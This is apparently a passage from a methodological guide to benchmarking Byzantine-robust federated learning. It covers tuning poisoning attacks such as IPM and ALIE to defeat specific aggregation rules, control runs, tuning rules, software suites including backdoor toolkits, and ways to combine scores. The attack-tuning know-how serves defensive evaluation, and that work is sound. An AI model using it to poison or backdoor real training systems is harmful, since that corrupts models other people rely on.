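An attack strength that badly distorts the output of one aggregation rule may not affect another. In the four-agent example from the first section, the honest agents send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). The table gives the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean when the attacker uses IPM at four strengths. Krum is again the version that ignores the f farthest updates.

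| IPM strength ε | Plain mean | Trimmed mean, f = 1 | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.41 | 2.60 | 5.20 |
| 0.5 | 3.29 | 2.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 2.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 24.13 | 2.60 | 0 |

At ε = 0.5 or more, Krum looks perfect and the plain mean looks bad. At ε = 0.1, Krum has the largest error in the row, because the attacker's update is close enough to the honest outlier (1, 2, 3) to make that outlier look typical, and Krum outputs it. The trimmed mean has the same error at all four strengths, because the attacker's value is always the smallest for each parameter and how small it is doesn't matter. A benchmark that tests only one of these values of ε favours some rules by not testing them at their weakest.

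The library of González and colleagues offers optimised variants called Opt-IPM and Opt-ALIE. For each set of honest updates, they proceed as follows:

1. Compute the honest mean.
2. For each strength in a preset list, build the malicious update and aggregate it with the honest ones.
3. Use the strength for which the output lies farthest from the honest mean.

In the example, this search would pick ε = 0.1 against Krum and ε = 10 against the plain mean. The list has to include both small and large values, since a search starting at 0.5 would miss Krum's failure. Step 2 should run the complete defence, including any pre-aggregation step, because clipping or mixing can change which strength does the most damage.

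Searching takes time because every candidate requires another aggregation. In the slowest case in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark on MNIST, each training round took 97 times as long under the Fang attack as without an attack. ALIE and IPM with fixed strengths added far less time. Trying fewer candidates or searching only every few rounds saves time but weakens the attacker's search, so the benchmark should report the search settings.

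### Does the largest error in one round do the most damage?

In mean estimation, if each attacker behaves as if it held a fixed vector, the distance in one round is also the final distance from the optimum under most standard aggregation rules (see the section on learning tasks).

In other problems, the direction of the error matters too. In a direction with curvature μ, a constant error e keeps the model e/μ from the optimum, by the earlier argument for long training. The excess loss there is e²/(2μ), so the same error adds 100 times as much loss in a direction with curvature 0.01 as in one with curvature 1. The search by González and colleagues measures only the length of the error, so it scores equally long errors the same in both directions.

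An attack's effect also depends on how its errors combine over rounds. Errors that point in unrelated directions from round to round largely cancel, while a smaller error that always points the same way accumulates. An attack whose strength changes every round to maximise the distance could therefore do less lasting harm than one whose strength is constant.

In one run reported by González and colleagues, ten honest agents held data sorted by label, two attackers joined them, and the server used the trimmed mean after clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing. The defence performed well under Opt-ALIE but did worse under the two other attacks, so using the best strength for ALIE did not guarantee a strong attack. This does not refute the one-round target, because Opt-ALIE searches only along σ. Perhaps no strength in that direction could move the aggregate far, or perhaps the aggregate moved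 far and training recovered. Recording the distance in every round, for every attack, would distinguish these explanations.

Until there is better evidence, the safest approach is to use the one-round search to find candidates, since it takes little compute. The designer can then run full training under the optimised variant and under three or four constant strengths, and keep whichever gives the lowest final accuracy. This selection should be repeated for each defence, because the strongest setting against one may be harmless to another.

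### How the ranking of attacks changes

Zhang and colleagues tested the defences in their benchmark against eight attacks on updates. The table gives the mean accuracy under each attack across the defences, two training algorithms and two data splits, so a lower figure means a more damaging attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| IPM | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
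| ALIE | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |

Gaussian noise is the seventh strongest attack on MNIST but the strongest on CIFAR-10. ALIE falls from third to last, causing a drop of only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10. Someone who chose the three strongest attacks on MNIST and reused them on CIFAR-10 would miss all three of the strongest attacks there.

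Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ALIE on CIFAR-10 to the small z the formula produces, and conclude that z needs tuning by hand. The formula depends only on n and f, so it cannot adjust z to the task. In one of their settings, with 4 attackers among 20 agents, it gives z = 0.16. ALIE still did some damage where honest updates varied most. With FedSGD, it lowered mean accuracy from 63.0% to 57.7% on uneven CIFAR-10 data, but only from 74.7% to 74.4% on IID data.

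The ranking of attacks also changes within MNIST. Averaged over the two training algorithms, accuracy under Min-Sum fell from 89% on IID data to 25% on uneven data, while accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 62% to 72%.

The success of Gaussian noise and sign flipping seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, who call such attacks naive. Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over defences. According to Zhang and colleagues, Krum, the median and the geometric median handle both attacks well, but defences that rely on outlier detection without robust statistics often do not. A few complete failures can lower an average a lot. The table therefore ranks attacks against a particular collection of defences, with particular strengths, and the attack with the lowest average may not be the most damaging to any single defence.

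Recalibrating attacks can change their ranking again. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, adjusts ALIE and IPM to the larger variance of honest updates on uneven data. It reports that the adjusted versions often outperform Min-Max and Min-Sum, which it describes as specialised attacks for such data. This is plausible because these attacks can lie on the same lines, differing only in their distance from the mean. At z = 0.34, ALIE is about a third as far from the mean as a typical honest update, while Min-Sum always moves as far out as the farthest one. An untuned ALIE can therefore do worse than Min-Sum solely because it stays closer to the mean.

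The result also weakens conclusions from older benchmarks. A defence that withstood ALIE on uneven data at the formula's z may have faced only a weak version of the attack. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* finds that heterogeneity gives attackers more leeway. If a benchmark sweeps over data splits without retuning the attack for each one, the attack becomes relatively weaker as the data become more uneven, and the defence looks less sensitive to heterogeneity than it is.

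### A minimal suite

The following seven attacks cover the weaknesses above with little overlap. They are all untargeted, so a benchmark used to support claims about backdoors needs additional attacks.

| Attack | Setting | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | s large enough to ruin plain averaging | Exposes defences that fail to limit large updates, and coding errors, at almost no cost |
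| Label flipping | A stated label mapping, applied to all of the attackers' data | Represents an ordinary fault and requires no knowledge of other agents |
| IPM | Search from ε = 0.1 or lower to above (n − f)/f | Finds reversed aggregates, and replaces a separate sign-flipping attack |
| ALIE | Search over positive z, including values above the formula's | Finds small errors that build up, especially in median-type rules |
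| Mimic | Uneven data only, with several choices of the agent to copy | Finds rules that neglect honest minorities, even if plain averaging is unharmed |
| Min-Sum | γ calculated from the farthest honest update, with each of the three directions p | Tests filters based on distance |
| Tailored attack | Built for the defence, with knowledge of its settings | Tests the mechanism that the general attacks may never reach |

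Min-Sum is preferable to Min-Max in a small suite because it requires no search and is at most slightly weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on eight combinations of data set, algorithm and split. Mean accuracy under Min-Sum was at most 0.7 points higher than under Min-Max, and in one combination it was 10.7 points lower.

The tailored attack matters most for defences that do something other than aggregate one round of updates. For example, none of the other six attacks is designed to match FLDetector's predictions. For a simple rule such as the trimmed mean, the searches over ε and z already use the defence, so they can serve as the tailored attack.

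Using seven attacks instead of two increases the sample configuration of González and colleagues from 144 runs to 504, not counting tuning runs. A designer without enough compute for that can test Gaussian noise once per defence instead of in every cell of the grid. Mimic does not need to be tested on IID data, where all the rules that Karimireddy and colleagues tested kept accuracy above 90%.

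## Comparison runs, tuning rules and software

Designers need to compare accuracy under attack with other runs to interpret it, but the obvious comparison, the drop from the attack-free score, can mislead. On the heart-disease data in Malkani's audit, with one attacker, the defence centered clipping was slightly more accurate than plain averaging, at 65.0% against 64.3%, averaged over attacks and attackers. The drops alone would suggest that the defence made things worse, because centered clipping fell 8.4 points from an attack-free 73.4%, while plain averaging fell 6.6 points from 70.9%.

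### Six runs and what their differences mean

If the designer turns honest agents into attackers, a full comparison takes six runs per seed:

- plain averaging with all n agents honest
- the defence with all n agents honest
- plain averaging on the n − f honest agents alone
- the defence on the n − f honest agents alone, which is the leave-out control
- plain averaging under attack
- the defence under attack

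Only the last two depend on the attack, so the designer can reuse the others for the whole attack suite.

| Difference between | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Defence and plain averaging, all agents honest | The cost of the defence when nobody attacks |
| Plain averaging under attack and on the honest agents alone | The harm the attack does without a defence |
| Defence and plain averaging, both under attack | The benefit of the defence |
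| Leave-out control and defence with all agents honest | The loss of the attackers' honest data |
| Defence under attack and leave-out control | The damage the attack does despite the defence |
| Defence under attack and plain averaging on the honest agents alone | The whole remaining gap to attack-free training on honest data |

If the designer instead adds attackers to a fixed honest group, no honest data is lost. The leave-out control is then the same run as the defence without attack, so four runs are enough.

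When the defence is run without an attack, it should keep the assumed f that it has under attack, because an operator who fears one attacker has to configure the rule for one even when there is no attack. Plain averaging should weight agents the same way as the defence. On the skin images, the weighted median scored 48.9% without attack, which is 0.7 points below unweighted plain averaging and 5.9 points below weighted plain averaging. Only the second difference measures the loss caused by using the median.

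Han, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *FedSecurity*, consider nearly all existing defences impractical because attacks are rare and the defences lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. If a defence lowers accuracy by c points without an attack and raises it by g points under one, it improves average accuracy only if more than c/(c + g) of training runs are attacked. With c = 5 and g = 20, the threshold is one run in five. An operator who fears a single disastrous model more than a slightly worse average would use the defence even if attacks were much rarer.

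But "nearly all" may be too strong. With the audit's linear models, unweighted centered clipping came within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the skin images and breast cancer data, and beat it by 2.5 points on the heart data. The median scored 5.3 points below plain averaging on the skin images.

### Separating lost data from attack damage

Malkani splits the drop under attack into two parts:

1. Train the defence with every agent honest and record the score, M_clean.
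2. Remove the would-be attacker, train the same defence on the remaining agents with the same assumed f, and record M_control.
3. Put the agent back as an attacker, train again and record M_attacked.
4. For each seed, compute

M_attacked − M_clean = (M_control − M_clean) + (M_attacked − M_control).

The first bracket measures the effect of losing the attacker's honest data, and the second measures the true attack damage, with negative values indicating losses. The equation holds for any value of M_control because that term cancels, so the accuracy of the split depends on the control run.

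The three runs should therefore differ only in what the one agent does. In the audit, all hospitals draw their training batches from one random stream, so removing a hospital would change every later draw. Malkani has the absent hospital draw its batch each round without training on it, so the others get the same batches in all three runs. The Gaussian attack is an exception because its noise comes from the same stream. A designer can avoid the problem by giving each agent, and the attack, its own random generator.

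The table gives the two parts, in percentage points, when the largest institution attacks, which is Cleveland for the heart data and centre 0 for the skin images. Attack damage is the average over all attacks except ALIE.

| Rule | Heart, lost data | Heart, attack | Skin, lost data | Skin, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Plain mean, weighted | −1.9 | −15.7 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
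| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Centered clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Centered clipping, weighted | −3.1 | −11.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |
| Multi-Krum | invalid | invalid | −13.5 | +2.0 |

On the heart data, the median loses 18.8 points in total, more than the 15.4 lost by plain averaging. Missing data accounts for a loss of 19.1 points, and the attack has no measurable effect (+0.3 ± 0.5). Without the control, a hospital network might have discarded the median even though it had stopped the attack.

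The weighted median on the skin images is the opposite case. It loses 11.4 points to missing data and 25.1 to the attack, because the attacker holds most of the weight and the rule outputs the attacker's update. When any two of the other five centres attacked, the rule lost nothing to missing data or to the attack, because it ignores those centres' updates anyway.

Malkani calls the loss of data unavoidable, but the number of points lost also depends on the rule. When Cleveland was absent, plain averaging lost 8.2 points and the median lost 19.1. Much of the median's loss therefore comes from how it combines the three remaining hospitals, which is a good reason to run plain averaging on the honest agents in addition to the leave-out control.

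The control also has fewer centres than the attacked run, which explains some of the positive figures. Multi-Krum with an assumed f of 1 averages all updates but one. In the control, there are five honest centres and it drops one of them. Under attack there are six centres, and if it drops the attacker, it averages all five honest ones. The attacked run can then beat the control even if the attack itself did not help. With weighted rules, removing one large centre can also let another dominate, as Hungary does in the heart data once Cleveland is removed.

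In the breast cancer data, where the largest region holds only 28.6%, most rules lost more to the attack than to the missing records. Plain averaging lost 3.8 points to the missing records and 18.8 to the attack. The unweighted median was an exception, losing 4.4 points to the missing records and 3.6 to the attack.

### Why ALIE breaks the comparison

As the previous section explained, the mean that ALIE starts from in the audit includes the attacker's own honest update, which the control removes.

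The weighted median on the skin images is an extreme case of this. With six agents and one attacker, the published formula gives a strength of zero, so the attacker sends that mean unchanged. If the attacker is the largest centre, the weighted median returns exactly what it sent, and the aggregate in every round is an average over all six centres. The attacked run then uses data from all six centres, while the control uses data from only five.

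The distortion reached +24.9 points. Malkani describes it as inflated attack damage, but he subtracts the control result from the attacked result, so a positive figure is an apparent gain. He was right to leave ALIE out of his runs. A new benchmark can include ALIE if the attacker computes the mean and spread from the remaining honest agents only.

### A second use for the control

The leave-out runs also show what an institution gives up by not taking part. Malkani scored each control on the absent hospital's own test patients. A heart hospital lost up to 34.4 points by staying out, and a skin centre lost up to 42.0. Under the weighted median and weighted geometric median, however, the five smaller skin centres lost at most 0.7 points by staying out. They had gained almost nothing by joining, and they could not have learned this from the joint model's accuracy.

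### Tuning rules fixed in advance

A defence can win a comparison because somebody tuned it more carefully. The audit's procedure is a useful model:

1. Reproduce a published result with its original settings. Malkani's plain averaging matched the published heart-disease score of 74.8% seed for seed.
2. Set aside validation data. He used 10% of the training data and kept the test set out of every choice.
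3. Write down the rule for each choice before the main runs, and date it.
4. Choose the settings by those rules and lock them.
5. Run the grid and score it on the test set.

The published settings were unsuitable for comparing defences. They end training after 15 rounds on the heart data and 9 on the skin images, before plain averaging has converged, so a defence that merely learns slowly would have looked weak. On the breast cancer data, the published learning rate caused half of the 20 attack-free runs to collapse.

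For those last two data sets, Malkani's rule was to use the largest candidate learning rate at which no run collapsed, and it failed both times. On the breast cancer data, two of the 20 validation splits fell short of the required score at every rate, so he excluded them from the criterion and extended the screening from 200 to 400 rounds. On the skin images, no run collapsed, so the rule gave 0.3, the highest rate on the list, and training never settled. He replaced it with the published rate of 0.01. Both changes are on record, so readers can judge them. The second is closer to a judgement call than to a rule, and he would have avoided it if the rule had also required the score to settle.

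He set the stopping round at the earliest round after which the mean validation score over 20 seeds never fell more than 0.5 points below its late average. The late average covers rounds 151 to 200, or 301 to 400 for the breast cancer data. This plateau rule gave 106 rounds for the heart data, 243 for breast cancer and 101 for the skin images. Each run's score is the mean of its last three evaluations, which reduces the effect of an unusually good or bad final round. González and colleagues' library instead scores each run by its highest test accuracy, which amounts to choosing the stopping round on the test data.

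The number of training rounds must also be enough for runs with attackers on the most uneven data split, so the designer should check a few of these runs before settling on a number.

### Equal search budgets

An equal budget gives every defence the same number of tuning runs, however many settings it has. A rule with one setting might be tested at ten values, and a rule with two settings at ten pairs of values. Otherwise, part of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and their validation scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 3.1 points above the true value on average, while the score of a rule with a single candidate has no such upward bias. Repeating the chosen setting with fresh seeds on the test set removes the bias, but a defence keeps a real advantage if it alone had the chance to find a better setting.

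A benchmark needs a separate policy for setting the learning rate. Malkani uses the same rate for every rule on a given data set, which isolates the effect of the rule but may suit some rules better than others. Zhang and colleagues lower the rate for some defences that converge slowly on uneven data, which helps those defences but no longer separates the effect of the rule from that of the rate. If compute allows, tuning the rate for every defence with the same budget is fairer than either approach, though it measures something slightly different, which is how well each defence does at its best.

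The effects of other training settings can be mistaken for effects of the defence. In *Blades*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) found that four of six robust rules failed on Fashion-MNIST when only 10% of the agents sent noise. The honest agents' gradients had exploded, and limiting gradient lengths or adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, reduced the problem. On CIFAR-10 under ALIE, agent momentum consistently made the rules more robust, while server momentum hardly helped and sometimes lowered accuracy. If only one defence in a comparison uses agent momentum, its lead may come from the momentum rather than the aggregation rule.

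A defence has an unfair advantage if it is tuned under the same attacks used to evaluate it. Malkani avoided this when setting the radius of centered clipping by starting from the typical distance between honest updates and the previous aggregate, and accepting another value only if it clearly raised validation accuracy. A designer who prefers to tune under attack should reserve at least one attack for evaluation.

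### Shared seeds and paired intervals

A seed fixes the starting weights, the batches and any other random draws. If two defences run on the same seeds, part of the chance variation affects both and cancels in the difference. With S seeds, let d be the difference between the two scores on one seed. The 95% interval for the mean difference is

mean(d) ± t · s_d/√S,

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and t is 2.09 for 20 seeds and 4.30 for three.

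Suppose each defence's score has a standard deviation of 3 points and the scores correlate at 0.9 across seeds. Then s_d = 3 · √(2 · 0.1) = 1.34, and 20 shared seeds give an interval of ±0.6 points. The interval would be ±1.9 points with 20 separate seeds for each defence, and ±3.3 points with only three shared seeds. The three seeds in the sample configuration of González and colleagues are therefore enough to detect a collapse but not a difference of two points.

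The audit shows the same effect in practice. On the breast cancer data, the interval for how much the attack damaged plain averaging was ±2.1 points with one attacker and 20 seeds, and ±4.5 points with five seeds and pairs of attackers that included the largest region. Zhang and colleagues report averages without intervals, so readers cannot tell whether a one-point gap between two of their defences is more than noise.

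Intervals over seeds leave out the uncertainty from a small test set. The four heart hospitals have 254 test patients in total. At 73% accuracy, a different sample of patients could easily shift the score by 5 points, while the intervals over seeds are about ±0.4. This uncertainty applies fully to claims about a defence's accuracy, but less to comparisons between two defences, because only the patients on whom they disagree affect the difference.

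### How grids grow

Each new dimension multiplies the number of runs. The sample configuration of González and colleagues has 144 runs, from 4 values of f, 3 data splits, 2 rules, 2 attacks and 3 seeds, but it includes neither plain averaging nor a run without attackers. Adding plain averaging under attack takes 72 more runs. Running plain averaging and the two rules without attackers takes at least 27 more, which brings the total to at least 243.

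Zhang and colleagues' 2,040 settings combine 15 attacks, 17 defences, 2 data sets, 2 training algorithms and 2 data splits. Their tables also include plain averaging and a column without attacks, which bring the full grid to 16 × 18 × 8 = 2,304. Both figures count settings, so using three seeds would require three times as many runs.

Malkani was able to train 54,214 models because they are all linear. For the skin images, he ran a fixed, pretrained network once to turn each picture into 1,280 numbers, then trained only the final layer, which made the 27,620 runs of that main grid feasible.

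The number of runs is also a poor guide to total computing time if some defences are slow. In Zhang and colleagues' timings on MNIST, most of the robust rules based on simple statistics took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, which is very fast. DeepSight, a backdoor defence that tests every agent's model on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging.

### What to cut first

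**Some runs add no information.** The audit skipped configurations in which a rule is invalid for the group size. Duplicates are easier to miss. A sample configuration in *Blades* combines zero or five attackers, two rules and three attack settings into 12 trials. The attack setting makes no difference when there are no attackers, so those six trials include only two distinct experiments, and eight trials in total would be enough.

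**Weak attacks can be dropped after a screening stage.** With the seven-attack suite from the previous section, the sample grid of González and colleagues has 168 settings, or 1,680 runs at ten seeds. The designer can run every setting once and keep the two attacks that do the most damage on validation data for each combination of f, split and rule. Running those on ten fresh seeds takes 480 runs, for a total of 648 including screening. The screening runs should not count towards the final scores, because the designer chose the attacks for the damage they did in those runs. Keeping two attacks rather than one lowers the risk that an unlucky seed eliminates the most damaging attack.

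Designers can skip intermediate levels at first, since two values of f and two data splits usually show whether a defence degrades, and then add levels around the point where it starts to fail. They can also leave out a second easy image data set if the first already separates the defences.

Benchmark designers who need to save compute should still keep the comparison runs and enough rounds for training to level off, because they cannot interpret the remaining results if either is cut. If compute is still short, using a smaller model is better than going from ten seeds to two.

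### Software

Five published suites cover most of this work, with different strengths. They include FLPoison, by Zhang and colleagues, and *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which covers only backdoors.

| Suite | Attacks | Data and models | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blades | Noise, sign flipping, label flipping, IPM, ALIE, Min-Max | Motion-sensor data divided by person, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Large searches over settings |
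| FedSecurity | Zeroed, random and reversed models, backdoors, reconstruction of private data | Logistic regression up to large language models | Language models and real devices |
| FLPoison | Eight attacks on updates, label flipping, six backdoors | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | A wide choice of attacks and defences |
| ByzFL | Sign flipping, label flipping, IPM, ALIE and optimised versions of the last two | MNIST in its examples | Sweeps over f and heterogeneity |
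| BackFed | 14 backdoor attacks | Images, sentiment analysis and next-word prediction | Backdoors, including on data divided by user |

FLPoison covers six of the seven attacks in the suggested suite, all but the tailored one. ByzFL's published list includes only three, but of the two libraries, only ByzFL searches for the best IPM and ALIE strength in every round. It also offers four pre-aggregation steps, including nearest-neighbour mixing and bucketing. Its aggregation rules can be run on arrays without training a model, which suits the mean-estimation tests described earlier.

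Blades generates its grid from one configuration file and spreads the runs over several processors or machines. Li and colleagues used it for about 1,500 trials with FedSGD and FedAvg, with 30 agents for the motion-sensor data and 60 for the two image data sets. A suite should support both algorithms because a defence tested with FedSGD can fail with FedAvg. DnC, which filters updates by their main direction of variation, had been tested with FedSGD and up to 20% attackers. With FedAvg on Fashion-MNIST, it failed when only 5% of the agents used sign flipping.

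FedSecurity is part of FedML, a general library for federated learning, so it can use FedML's models and run on separate devices instead of one simulated network. Its three basic Byzantine attacks are crude by the standards of the previous section, and a designer would have to add tuned attacks through its programming interface.

BackFed trains its agents in parallel. Dao and colleagues report that with 100 agents per round on CIFAR-10, BackFed took less than a seventh of FLPoison's time. In their standard test, the attackers start after the model has converged and attack for 300 rounds. Training then continues for another 300 rounds without them to measure how long the backdoor lasts. The server has no clean data of its own, so the test excludes defences that need such data.

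Developers' comparisons with rival suites need checking. González and colleagues write that Blades is not designed for others to extend, but Li and colleagues, who developed Blades, name extensibility as a design goal and give short examples of how to add an attack. Li and colleagues list FedSecurity, under an earlier name, as lacking FedSGD, while Han and colleagues, who developed FedSecurity, include FedSGD among its supported algorithms. Those two groups may be describing different versions of FedSecurity.

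Published code also contains errors that change results. Dao and colleagues found that most backdoor attacks add the trigger after the image is preprocessed, whereas a real attacker can only alter the original image. The code for the A3FL attack allowed triggered images to take values outside the valid range, and the attack became much weaker when this was corrected. The code for another attack, 3DFed, included a faulty copy of the DeepSight defense that was worse at detecting malicious updates, which made the attack look more effective than it was.

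Definitions also differ in small ways. Li and colleagues print an example of ALIE that adds one standard deviation to the mean, while the usual version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation that depends on n and f. Before using any suite, a designer can run it on the four vectors from the first section's worked example. The trimmed mean should be (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), and the outputs for Krum and the attacks will show which version of each the suite contains.

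Maintenance matters as much as a suite's list of attacks, because machine-learning libraries change quickly. Li and colleagues state that they maintain the code for Blades, and González and colleagues built ByzFL for continuous development, but such statements date from publication and may be out of date. The date of the last change, the developers' replies to recent bug reports and a trial run of the sample configuration on a current version of PyTorch are better evidence. For a published benchmark, the designer should also record the exact version of the suite and keep a copy, since a later correction to one attack can change every score in the table.

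## Combining results across attacks into one score

With the suggested suite of seven attacks, the sample configuration of González and colleagues yields 84 accuracies for each rule after averaging over seeds, one for every combination of attack, number of attackers and data split. Readers want to know which rule is best, so most papers reduce such a table to one or two numbers, and the method they use can change which rule ranks first.

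### Five candidate scores

Let s₁ to s_K be a rule's accuracies on the shared test set under K attacks, and let s₀ be its accuracy without an attack. W(f) is the lowest of the K accuracies when the group contains f attackers.

| Score | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | (1/K) · Σ s_k | How accurate is the model if the attack is a random pick from the suite? |
| Worst-case accuracy | min s_k | How accurate is the model if the attacker picks the most damaging attack in the suite? |
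| Attack impact | (s₀ − s_k)/s₀ | What share of its attack-free accuracy does the rule lose? |
| Largest f survived | the largest F with W(f) ≥ r − L for every f from 0 to F | How many attackers can join before the loss exceeds L points? |
| Area under the curve | (1/F) · Σ ½(W(f) + W(f + 1)), with f from 0 to F − 1 | How accurate is the model on average, if all numbers of attackers up to F are about equally likely? |

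In the fourth row, r is a reference accuracy. The accuracy of plain averaging over only the honest agents is a good choice for r, because a rule then can't score better by having low accuracy without attacks. The last two scores also work with the accuracy under a single attack in place of W(f), but then they apply only to that attack.

### Mean and minimum

The following accuracies are invented.

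| Rule | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 86% | 85% | 31% | 72.5% | 31% |
| B | 74% | 71% | 70% | 68% | 70.75% | 68% |

Rule A has a higher mean than rule B but a lower minimum. The better choice for an operator depends on how often attack 4 occurs. If it makes up a share p of all attacks and the other three are equally common, the expected accuracy is 86.3 − 55.3p for A and 71.7 − 3.7p for B, so A is better when p is below 28%. Using the mean amounts to assuming that p is 25%, only because the suite contains four attacks. An attacker who knows that the server runs rule A will use attack 4 every time, which makes p 100%.

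The mean also depends on which attacks are in the suite, even when the rules being compared stay the same. If the designer adds a weak fifth attack, under which A scores 89% and B 75%, the means rise to 75.8% and 71.6%, and A's lead grows from 1.75 points to 4.2. If the fifth attack is instead a near copy of attack 4, with scores of 33% and 69%, the means become 64.6% and 70.4%, and B has the higher mean. Near copies are common, since several of the standard attacks differ only in strength. A designer who reports a mean should therefore average within each family of attacks first.

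Adding an attack can never raise the minimum, so padding the suite with weak attacks can't inflate a rule's score. But the minimum ignores every result except the lowest, so Rule B would get the same 68% if it scored 68% under all four attacks. The minimum is also useless for ranking rules that have collapsed. With ten classes, worst cases of 9.6% and 11.0% are both roughly chance accuracy.

### Attack impact

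*Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses attack impact to compare seven attacks. This measure works well for comparing attacks on one defence, because they all share the same attack-free accuracy. Using it to compare defences is risky, because a defence that performs badly without an attack has less accuracy to lose.

Their own table includes cases where the defense with the lower attack impact also has the lower accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, with 20% attackers, an attack by fake agents had an impact of 32.8% on Krum and 37.6% on the median. But Krum's accuracy without an attack was only 67.4%, against 80.6% for the median, so their accuracies under attack work out to 45.3% and 50.3%. The gap is wider under ALIE on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The impact was 2.5% on Krum and 13.7% on the trimmed mean, yet Krum ended at 60.4% accuracy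 and the trimmed mean at 68.9%.

Measuring every defence's loss against the same baseline accuracy keeps the defences in the same order as their accuracies under attack. Plain averaging reached 84.7% on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Relative to that baseline, Krum lost 46.5% and the median lost 40.6%, so the median ranks higher, as it does on accuracy. This score combines the accuracy a defence loses when there is no attack with the further accuracy it loses under attack, so the two losses should also be reported separately.

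Impact has no fixed maximum either. If an attack reduces a ten-class model to random guessing, the impact is 89% for a model that started at 90% accuracy and 80% for one that started at 50%.

For backdoors, Zhang and colleagues, the developers of FLPoison, add a similar ratio to the attack's failure rate:

accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack + 1 − attack success.

The best possible value is 2. In the reported tests, only Multi-Krum and FLAME, a defence that clusters and clips the updates and adds noise to them, reached about 1.75. Adding the two terms ranks some extreme cases oddly. A ten-class model that always answers with one class, other than the attacker's target, scores about 1.1. A model with full accuracy and a backdoor that always works scores only 1, although some operators would prefer it to the useless one-class model. Reporting accuracy and backdoor success in separate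 columns lets readers decide which matters more to them.

### Scores over the number of attackers

A rule must also pass at every smaller f for f to count as the largest f survived. This matters in an example from Das and Sen, who tested their validation-based defence on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, with shares of label-flipping attackers from 20% to 90%.

| Attackers | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
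|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.60% | 91.38% | 88.22% | 92.24% | 88.70% | 91.66% |

If the lowest acceptable accuracy is 90%, the highest share at which the defence passes is 90%. But it first fails at 70%, so it passes consistently only up to 60%. Das and Sen do not report the spread over runs, and the rises and falls in accuracy are probably noise. With more seeds, the defence might pass at every share or first fail at a lower one.

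The choice of L matters as much. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* reports worst-case results over six attacks on MNIST with 20 agents. With five, six and seven attackers, the median scored 88.1%, 86.8% and 57.8%, and the trimmed mean scored 87.9%, 75.4% and 31.7%. If L is 80%, the median passes with five and six attackers, but the trimmed mean passes only with five. If L is 70%, both pass with five and six. A designer should fix L before seeing the results, or show the curve.

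The area under the curve needs no threshold, but it depends on where the curve ends. Between five and six attackers, the average height is 87.4% for the median and 81.6% for the trimmed mean. Extending the range to seven attackers lowers these averages to 79.9% and 67.6%, which doubles the gap between them. The range should end at a number of attackers that every rule in the comparison permits. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of attackers on MNIST from 10% to 48%, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35%, the largest drop among the four defences they tested. But 48% meant 24 attackers among 50 agents, and the original Krum needs at least 51 agents when 24 are attackers.

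For a single design choice, the clearest score is often the largest number of attackers, f, that the method tolerates. In the truncated-quadratic paper's tests under IPM with 20 agents, the standard rules tolerated at least six attackers on their own. They tolerated four after bucketing and nine after nearest-neighbour mixing. Bucketing therefore lowered the number tolerated by at least two. Four is also the theoretical limit for buckets of two.

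The area is also flawed as a forecast because it gives nine attackers about the same weight as one, although one faulty agent is far more likely in most networks. Weighting each W(f) by the estimated probability of f attackers would be more accurate, but few operators have such estimates.

### The best round of each run

The heatmaps in ByzFL, the library of González and colleagues, combine rounds as well as attacks. For each attack, the library takes the highest test accuracy that the model reached at any point in training. The score is the lowest of these maxima:

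min over attacks k of (max over rounds t of s_k(t)).

González and colleagues argue for the outer minimum, which is taken over attacks, because rules often do well against the attacks their designers had in mind and badly against others. Scoring by the worst case treats all rules alike, whichever attacks they were built to resist. This is a good argument, but it doesn't support taking the maximum over rounds.

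A run that peaks at 80% and ends at 12% counts as 80%. The server could have kept the better model only with information about when to stop. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how much difference that information can make.

| Round | Accuracy under attack 1 | Accuracy under attack 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 45% | 65% | 45% |
| 200 (last) | 12% | 82% | 12% |

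ByzFL's score is 80%, the lower of the two peaks. To achieve it, the server would have to stop at round 50 under the first attack and continue to round 200 under the second, with no information about which attack is under way. If it has to choose one of these rounds in advance, it can guarantee at most 45%. If it trains to the end, it guarantees 12%.

A server with clean validation data could choose the stopping round on its own. The benchmark should apply that stopping rule and score the chosen model on separate test data. All other defences should get the same validation data, since they could use it for more than stopping. Without such data, the server could ask each agent how well the model does on the agent's own examples and take the median report. If most agents are honest, the median lies within the range of the honest reports, though if the agents' data differ greatly, that range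 may be too wide to show when accuracy starts to fall.

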